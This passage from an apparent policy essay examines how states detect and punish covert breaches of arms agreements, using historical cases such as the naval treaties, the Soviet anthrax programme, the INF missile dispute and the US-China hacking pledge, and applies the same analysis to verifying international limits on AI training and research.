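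Students playing for small sums are poor substitutes for cabinets, but a more important difference is that these pairs had no agreed rule. Each player had to discover linked punishment alone and guess whether the partner had discovered it too. States could write the link into a treaty, which might make the threat clearer and prevent the half-hearted punishment seen in the laboratory. However, the experiments favored linkage in one respect, because every player saw exactly what the partner had done. With hidden breaches and false alarms, the pairs would have had more occasions to punish by mistake, and cooperation in the easy game would have been at greater risk.

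### Breaches that never enter the data

Every observational study described here starts from a breach or an exit that somebody noticed. Suppose 30 of 100 states secretly violate an arms agreement and their partners catch three. A dataset would list three violators and 97 states in good standing, 27 of which were cheating. If each of the three loses 5 units of benefit in other fields, a researcher might correctly report a loss of 5 units per known violation. But the average loss across all 30 violators is only 0.5 units, and a government deciding whether to cheat would care about that figure.

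The three cases may not be typical either. Partners are more likely to catch a large programme than a small one, and more likely to catch a state with many enemies because it is watched more closely. Those enemies may have been looking for a reason to cut ties, so the measured loss could be larger than a better-liked state would suffer for the same offence. A friendly government may also keep quiet about a breach, so researchers never learn of it.

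How states respond to open withdrawal is a poor guide to how they would respond to secret cheating. The states in Schmidt's data had announced their withdrawal, and in all but two of the 222 cases the recorded timing matched the treaty's own rules. Their partners could therefore stop complying, rearrange their defences and plan for the loss. A state that cheats in secret benefits from its partners' compliance until they find out. They may then react more angrily than they would to a lawful exit, because the state has also lied to them. But the accused state can deny a hidden breach, as it could not deny an announced withdrawal, and partners that are unsure whether to believe it may do nothing. Schmidt also points out that the register omits states that stop complying without giving notice.

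When a government falls or a defector brings out documents, historians can sometimes learn of violations that the government's partners missed, and compare what the partners knew with how they acted. Such discoveries are too rare and uneven for a statistical study, but they let historians examine individual agreements closely.

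## Four agreements with little or no verification

Four agreements show how states behave after promising something that others cannot easily check. They are the naval limits of 1922, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles after its inspections ended, and a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to hack companies for commercial secrets. In each case the states had other dealings that a breach could have put at risk.

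### Why governments leave inspectors out

Inspectors who can find a hidden weapons factory can also find things their host has good reason to hide. A search of a military base for banned missiles may reveal how best to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting state may prefer to use what it has learned by attacking or building up its own forces.

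In their model, one state watches another that could arm in secret. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes visible at once and gives the state an advantage A over what it would have if the agreement had simply collapsed. S is how much better off the two states together are with the agreement than without it, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. If q is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, an agreement without inspectors is possible only if

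δ[λ + q(1−λ)]S ≥ δλA − k.

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, discounted by one period. The right-hand side is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. For example, with δ = 0.8, k = 1, λ = 0.1, A = 60 and S = 10, the watching state needs a q of at least 0.42. If the other state could arm faster, with λ = 0.15, the required q would rise to 0.74.

A state whose spies and satellites fall short of the required q needs inspectors to make up the difference. But the inspected state can safely allow q to rise only so far, and an agreement is possible only if the required q is within that limit. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, any q would be safe. Coe and Vaynman prove that some agreement would then be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

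Their clearest example is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003, where inspections thorough enough to verify compliance also threatened Saddam Hussein's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mistook Iraq's efforts to protect its leader for a sign that it was still hiding weapons programmes.

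Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements without inspectors mainly where states can see enough by their own means, as they could with battleships.

### Battleships, Pacific islands and China

The Washington Conference of 1921–22 settled several disputes together. In a naval treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships, and Japan 315,000. The treaty also barred these three countries from adding fortifications to many of their Pacific islands, which made it safer for Japan to accept a smaller fleet. In a second treaty, all five states except Italy promised to respect one another's islands in the Pacific. In a third, nine states promised to respect China's independence and territory.

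Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could count them. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but maintained that a "large excess would be readily detected". American officials also had a reason to avoid inspections, because Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the Philippines' defences.

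The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars, but never agreed on any. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. It was worried about its friends as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

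States did cheat on the naval limits where a breach was hard to see. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons by about a thousand tons or more. When one of them, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, Britain found it well over the limit. The risk of discovery was small, and so was the gain, because an extra thousand tons made a cruiser stronger but did little to change the balance between fleets.

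The link between the treaties was tested in 1931, when Japan seized Manchuria and openly broke its promises about China. In a public letter to Senator William Borah in February 1932, Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote that the Washington treaties depended on one another. The United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without stronger defences, partly because of what Japan had promised about China. Stimson implied that if Japan ignored those promises, the United States might reconsider its own.

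The United States never carried out this threat. It refused to recognize the puppet state that Japan set up in Manchuria, but it stayed within the naval limits, left Guam unfortified and went on trading with Japan. Japan could see that to punish it through the naval treaty, the United States would have had to pay for new warships during the Depression, when Congress had not yet funded all the ships that the treaty allowed.

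Japan later left the naval treaty openly. Coe and Vaynman attribute its departure to political change at home, where naval officers who resented a smaller fleet had gained influence over those who supported the treaties. The treaties' opponents wanted equality with the United States, which would have taken another 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest permitted size. Japan could not have hidden six battleships, and the treaty allowed any member to end it with two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built the giant battleship *Yamato* behind screens that hid its hull, and American intelligence underestimated the ship for most of the Second World War, but Japan could hardly have hidden a whole fleet this way.

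R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an opinion piece against binding AI agreements, presents Japan's exit as a warning, because the other powers had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But they had two years to change those plans, and they would not have had that time if Japan had cheated in secret. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for over a decade. Japan's exit led to a naval arms race but little punishment in other fields. The United States did not give notice that it would end its trade treaty with Japan until 1939, and it did so over the war in China.

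### Germ weapons during détente

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons, but allowed defensive research and provided for no inspections. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, states that wanted such weapons should not have been able to agree on a ban like this, because a laboratory that develops weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. They probably signed it anyway partly because the United States had already renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, so it gave up nothing further by signing.

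The Soviet Union had much to lose in other fields. In the year of the convention, it signed agreements with the United States on missiles and missile defences, bought large quantities of American grain and negotiated a trade agreement. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had a policy he called linkage, under which Soviet leaders would have to show restraint in some fields to gain benefits in others.

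The Soviets nevertheless started a huge secret programme within a few years. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Biopreparat, a research organization founded in the mid-1970s, pretended to do civilian work while it developed weapons. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American officials did not learn the full extent of the work there until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

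#### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped over the city. At least 68 people died. The first public report came six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found evidence whose significance they had missed, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

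The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American account. Other scientists pointed out that even an accidental release might have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson found that charge unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened his doubts about the Sverdlovsk accusation, which turned out to be true.

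In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, when he saw autopsy samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. A map also placed nearly all the victims within a narrow strip downwind of the plant. He published this conclusion in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. Even then he estimated that less than a gram had escaped, so defensive research remained possible. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have escaped.

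#### What happened when the proof arrived

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks later and did not mention the programme. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. On 1 June, Bush and Gorbachev signed a trade agreement and an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The next day, they discussed germ weapons privately at Camp David.

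The United States therefore had better evidence than ever while it was increasing its cooperation with the Soviet Union. Hoffman notes that the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home were pressing concerns at Malta. Punishing him through trade might have hurt the Soviet leader Washington most wanted to deal with.

Soviet documents that Hoffman obtained suggest another reason why linkage failed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day. In May, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world. The people who controlled the laboratories probably cared much less about grain or trade than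 the diplomats, who had most to lose from a quarrel with the West.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, continued the denials in August 1990. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, admitted the breach in 1992. He had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him about it. He could also blame the breach on a government that no longer existed. But a senior Russian general was still denying the Sverdlovsk story in 1998.

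Fifteen years passed between the convention taking effect in 1975 and the protest based on Pasechnik's evidence. If that were the average time to a reliable detection, the arms limit in the running example would need a bundle worth 37.5 a year, instead of 6, to protect it. One case cannot establish an average, and by the 1980s Soviet leaders had less to lose. The United States had already cut grain sales in January 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, so nobody can tell how much cooperation in other fields Moscow would have lost over the anthrax. But the programme expanded in the mid-1970s, when Soviet leaders still had a great deal to gain from détente, which suggests that even a large bundle may not deter a breach that leaders expect to keep hidden.

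The convention still has no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. Coe and Vaynman describe the same objection, though here the secrets were commercial.

### From the INF Treaty to New START

Throughout the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons. It still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both sides accepted inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile enough to evade satellite detection.

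The United States and the Soviet Union had first failed to agree on how far inspectors could go. The United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Under the solution Coe and Vaynman describe, inspectors got access to one production site and used a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that political upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit this argument.

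The inspections ended in 2001, after the two states had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The ban remained, but each side now had to rely on its own intelligence. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft, and Russia used this exception to disguise its tests. It fired the 9M729 over more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

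Longer inspections might not have prevented this. The continuous monitoring in Russia had covered one factory that made ballistic missiles, but a different organization, Novator, designed the 9M729. American intelligence found the missile without inspectors, though only after several years.

#### Eleven years without punishment

Russia began testing the missile as early as 2008, according to a report cited in DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and first accused Russia publicly in 2014, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. DW also cites a report that the Obama administration had held back, hoping for a compromise. In 2016 the two sides met in the treaty's commission for such disputes, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*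 says they made no progress.

By the end of 2018, American officials had raised the matter with Russia more than 30 times, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied wrongdoing, accused the United States of breaches of its own, and asked how it had detected the alleged violation. The answer could help an honest state clear its name, but it could also help a guilty one hide its next test. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was legal. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018.

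The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, about eleven years after the reported first test. In Fearon's model, an agreement with an eleven-year delay in response enforces itself at δ = 0.8 only if the yearly gain from cheating is less than a tenth of the yearly stake. The United States found the breach early in the second half of this delay. Leaving was an awkward punishment because it also freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles. President Trump had another reason to leave, since China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned. The withdrawal is therefore only partly evidence of how states punish a breach.

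#### Whether the punishment reached other agreements

The United States did impose a narrow penalty on Russia outside the treaty. In December 2017, it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile, targeting technology that could serve the banned programme.

The larger test was New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was due to expire in February 2021. The Biden administration could have punished the INF violation by letting New START lapse, but extended it for the full five years without any conditions about missiles in Europe. One reason is that New START depended less on trust, because it provided for inspections and exchanges of data. The United States would have lost these, along with the limit on Russia's warheads, if the treaty had ended. The extension is therefore good evidence that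 the United States did not link the two treaties. It is weaker evidence about Russia's reputation, which might have mattered more for a treaty without inspections.

In February 2023, President Putin linked New START to a separate dispute when he suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that he promised to keep to the treaty's weapons limits, and that the United States did the same while taking some countermeasures. Wasil and colleagues note that these included cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments let the dispute over Ukraine damage the treaty's verification but kept its limits in place.

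Both sides seem to have mostly stayed within the limits without inspections. An American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. But the limits were fairly easy to keep, because the treaty had only three years left when Russia suspended it and both sides had built their forces to fit them.

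New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing stockpile. These aims concerned the scope of New START more than the old violation. In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

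### Hacking for commercial secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal their intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. They did not ban spying for military or political purposes, and they set up no inspections. The threat of sanctions linked the agreement to other fields. In April 2015 Obama had authorized sanctions against hackers and those who profited from their hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose sanctions on Chinese companies.

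*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, gave the first detailed account of what followed. FireEye examined 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found a clear fall in break-ins that had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid bad publicity. Between the pledge and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

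The original decline began too early for the pledge or the 2015 sanctions threat to have caused it. In May 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, which fits the timing better. These were its first charges against another government's personnel for commercial hacking, although the officers were unlikely ever to stand trial. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some officials in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that pressure worked.

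Chinese military reform is the main rival explanation. Xi had been bringing hacking operations under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private profit. If some military hackers had been stealing secrets for companies on the side, these reforms would have reduced thefts even without American pressure. A Lawfare analysis of FireEye's findings treats the reforms as the main cause and gives American pressure a supporting role. FireEye also saw the decline across the United States and 25 other countries combined, most of which had made no threats against China. However, the largest reorganization of the military's hackers came at the end of 2015, after the decline was well under way, so the anti-corruption campaign and earlier reforms would have to explain how the decline began.

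The choice of targets suggests that outside pressure also mattered. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* reports that after the pledge there was little sign of economic espionage in the West, with a few exceptions, but that it continued unabated in Asia. A campaign against corruption should have reduced private theft everywhere, whereas a government worried about American sanctions would have been more careful about Western targets. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Fortune (2016) that public exposure, the charges and the threat of sanctions had all contributed.

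#### The later accusations

In 2016, American officials were not ready to say that China was fully complying, and in 2018 they openly accused it of breaking the pledge. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with running a hacking campaign from 2006 to 2018 in association with China's Ministry of State Security. If the charges are right, some commercial theft continued throughout the period when China was supposedly complying.

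The accusations also cast doubt on what the early reports had measured. Security companies can count only the break-ins they detect, so if the work passed from careless military units to more careful hackers in the intelligence services, detected theft could fall much faster than actual theft. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. For many targets, it was also unclear whether a theft broke the pledge, which covered only theft for commercial advantage. Stolen navigation technology, for example, could help an aircraft manufacturer or an air force.

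The United States did eventually punish the hacking through trade. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative listed cyber theft as one of four grounds for action against China, and the first tariffs followed in July. The other grounds included pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. The administration was also raising tariffs on many other countries, so it might well have imposed the ones on China without any hacking.

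### How far punishment crossed between fields

| Agreement | How others learned of a breach | Time from breach to public accusation | What the accuser then did in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaties | Japan invaded Manchuria openly | Months | Refused to recognize the conquest, but kept the naval limits and went on trading |
| Biological Weapons Convention | An accident, then a defector | About 5 years | Signed the INF Treaty, and a trade agreement after the defection |
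| INF Treaty | Intelligence about missile tests | About 6 years | Restricted exports to two companies and extended New START |
| Pledge against commercial hacking | Security companies and criminal investigators | About 3 years | Imposed tariffs, partly for other reasons |

Better detection would have helped in each of the three cases of hidden cheating, but it would probably not have been enough. The United States did little to reduce cooperation in other fields after it had convincing evidence about the germ weapons or the missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington protects the arms control process by keeping to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That may be part of the explanation. But in 1932, 1990 and 2021, the available punishment would also have required the United States to give up something it valued more than the deterrence it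 could expect.

The sanctions threat of 2015 was more specific than Stimson's and would have cost less to carry out. It targeted Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, and Xi's visit set a deadline. It helped to secure a promise, and perhaps a period of greater caution towards the West. Stimson announced the link between the Washington treaties after Japan had invaded, when Congress was visibly reluctant to pay for the ships.

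Distrust affected the terms of later agreements more than whether states made them. After accusing the Soviet Union of cheating on germ weapons, the United States insisted on inspectors for the INF missiles. Coe and Vaynman explain why states cannot always do this. A sensor at a factory gate could reveal a banned missile and little else, but an inspector looking for germ weapons might have to examine a company's whole laboratory. They suggest having a third party inspect and report only whether a state was complying. But the inspected state would have to believe that no rival's spies had joined the team, as the CIA's had in Iraq.

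## Agreements on artificial intelligence

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) could be as easy to monitor as the battleship treaty or as hard as the ban on germ weapons, depending on what it covered. The most advanced AI models are trained in buildings full of specialized chips that use as much electricity as a town. But only a few people may know of a new method that lets a developer train the same model on half as many chips.

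### What other states could detect

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, until the model performs well. Developers measure this work in calculations called floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which President Biden's 2023 executive order would have required a company to report, would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and roughly 40 megawatts of power. Governments can look for a secret site of that size with satellites, customs records and informers. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 chips for the same 100 days, and they would fit in an ordinary building.

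Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could find out. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the saved weights came from a declared run, partly by repeating some of the training. If a secret run had used 5 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method works only if inspectors can trust the chips' records and know where all the chips are.

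In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and four co-authors identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI training and deployment. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 88 percent of the time. But many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Ben Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could verify some important agreements without speculative advances in technology, though most would take preparation.

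Inspecting data centres also raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, because an inspector who can read a model's weights could steal the model. Researchers therefore want devices that would report whether a state is complying and reveal nothing else.

Limits on research are much harder to check than limits on training. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 1,300 in three years. A fixed limit on training therefore restrains less every year unless states also limit research into better methods. Much of that research needs few chips, so other states would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to detect it.

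In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads towards superhuman AI. It would also require anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work if states adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist and that new methods of developing AI could weaken the treaty.

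A foreign government can easily detect deployment when a company offers a model to the public, since it can open an account and test the model. A model that a company or an army uses only internally is harder to find. Monitoring the traffic between chips might help distinguish training from use, because training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions. But some newer training methods consist largely of having a model produce answers and grading them, which could look much like ordinary use.

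A promise about military use of AI may be the hardest to check. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a state could show inspectors a human-controlled version, then change the software the next day.

| What the agreement limits | What other states can see now | What needs access or new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Big data centres, power use, chip purchases | What the chips are computing |
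| Algorithmic research | Publications, hiring, reports from defectors | Nearly everything else, and no known device would help much |
| Deployment | Public products and published weights | Models in use only inside a company or an army |
| Military use | Exercises, official doctrine, some weapons tests | Who or what authorized a particular strike |

The stake needed to deter a covert breach rises as the chance of detection falls. A bundle of trade and other agreements large enough to protect a limit on big training runs could therefore be far too small to protect a ban on research, which is harder to detect.

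### When a lead might outlast the punishment

Linked punishment deters a state only if it will still hurt the state when it comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whoever first builds a machine far more capable than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. A state in that position would have no reason to fear tariffs. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI. A leader who believes this has little reason to give up a secret project to protect trade.

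Coe and Vaynman's condition for an agreement without inspectors shows how large such a lead would have to be. With the earlier figures (a discount factor of 0.8, a cost of 1 per attempt to arm and an agreement worth 10), the other state needs the following chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds.

| Advantage from success (A) | If 1 in 10 attempts succeeds | If 1 in 100 attempts succeeds |
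|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.42 | No detection needed |
| 100 | 0.86 | No detection needed |
| 300 | No agreement possible | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | No agreement possible | 0.87 |

When one attempt in ten succeeds, no agreement is possible if the advantage exceeds 112.5, even if the other state detects every failed attempt. The temptation to cheat depends on both the size of the lead and the chance that cheating will produce it, so a state that doubts its secret project will work may comply even when the lead would be enormous.

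The lead may also be short. Suppose it is worth 40 a year. If the rival catches up after one year, A = 40 and a detection probability of 0.19 is enough. A three-year lead requires a probability of 0.83, and a lead of four years or more rules out an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that AI discoveries have been spreading rapidly across borders and that a machine able to improve itself might run into sharply diminishing returns. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines could still threaten a state far ahead in AI, unless AI also helped that state find the submarines.

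Adding trade to the agreement helps if a state that gains a permanent lead by cheating would still lose the trade. Suppose such a lead is worth 200 and one attempt in ten succeeds. If trade raised the value of the agreement from 10 to 20, the two states could barely sustain it with nearly perfect detection. If success protected the cheater from losing trade, the agreement would fail even with that level of detection. The only deterrent would then be the risk of discovery before the project succeeded.

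States that fear a decisive lead may therefore want to act before anyone has one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to such a lead should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by hacking its data centres. Unlike a tariff, sabotage could stop a state from gaining the lead it broke the agreement to get. But the saboteur would need good intelligence about its rival's progress, and if it acted on a false alarm, it would be attacking a state that was keeping its promises.

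### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A state that is behind may agree not to race if it gets something in return. A preliminary draft paper by Stafford and Trager examines a bargain in which the leader offers some of its technology. They named the bargain after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build bombs.

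In the model, two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, either can pay 1 to do research, which produces a discovery with probability ν. A discovery that goes beyond existing knowledge has probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser pays κ. Each ordinary discovery is worth α per period, which goes to the leader if only it has the knowledge and is split equally if both states have it. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

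Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends for good and both race. The laggard then receives no more technology, and the leader is no longer certain to finish first.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, and expected accidents from each state's research lower both states' payoffs by 0.25 a period. The leader gains 0.45 a period by withholding one discovery, or about 8.6 in present value. If the laggard were too far behind to win, accidents from its research would lower the leader's payoff by only about 2.7 in total. To be deterred from withholding, the leader must therefore also fear losing the race, which would leave it 95 worse off than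 winning.

The laggard would do research even if it had no hope of winning, because research costs 1.25 a period and gives it a 40 percent chance of knowledge worth 8.6. The bargain gives it nearly as much knowledge for free, so it accepts unless it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.

In this example, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the harm from losing the race were 1 instead of 4, the bargain would fail at any gap, because the leader would not fear a race enough to share. A very valuable prize can therefore help this bargain, though it makes a simple promise of restraint harder to keep.

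If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race without being offered anything. If they are worth too much compared with the harm from accidents, both states race regardless of the gap between them.

#### When the two states cannot watch each other

Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain with poor monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk drew attention to the Soviet biological weapons programme. The bargain can survive if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. With other parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share from the start.

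In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to hand over one piece of technology at regular intervals. If the leader has a run of bad luck and the laggard catches up, the leader may have nothing left to give. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the bargain collapses even though the leader did not cheat.

Sharing technology can sometimes keep the laggard from racing when paying it money would fail. If the leader pays only money, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing earlier, so the leader may have no reason to pay at all. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to enforce the agreement by threatening to race.

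Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But alliances also protected many states, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek weapons. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was such a bargain, since the United States had not committed to helping every member and also shared technology with states outside the treaty.

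The current AI race does not obviously fit the model's favourable case. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA. In the model, a laggard with a good enough chance of catching up refuses the bargain. Trump has also made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Freely published AI models are another difficulty, because a laggard that can already copy much of the leader's technology has less to lose if official sharing ends.

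### Whether to sign anything

The R Street Institute piece that used Japan's exit from the naval treaty as a warning argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no binding limits. It also cites the ban on germ weapons, which the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq broke in secret. It argues that AI makes both withdrawal and secret violation likely. Counting a model's weights reveals little about what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty can look just like one that breaks it. The side that complied would then give up progress in return for a promise it could not check.

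R Street also worries that talks could produce bad commitments. In earlier talks, China sent diplomats without technical expertise, and the Trump administration put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of its side. Officials who need something to announce at a summit may accept limits that sound measurable but mean little to engineers. R Street would instead have the two countries discuss risks, agree on voluntary norms and set up ways to communicate in a crisis.

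This argument is strong against a treaty on algorithmic research but weaker against one on large training runs. R Street's claim that AI has nothing like naval tonnage overlooks the most advanced chips, which few factories can make and governments can count. Computing power measures a model's capabilities imperfectly, but tonnage had the same limitation for battleships.

A rival's secret breach also does the most damage when the side that complies has given up something it would otherwise have kept. The United States gave up little under the ban on germ weapons, since it had already renounced them. A leading AI power would give up much more by agreeing to stop training larger models.

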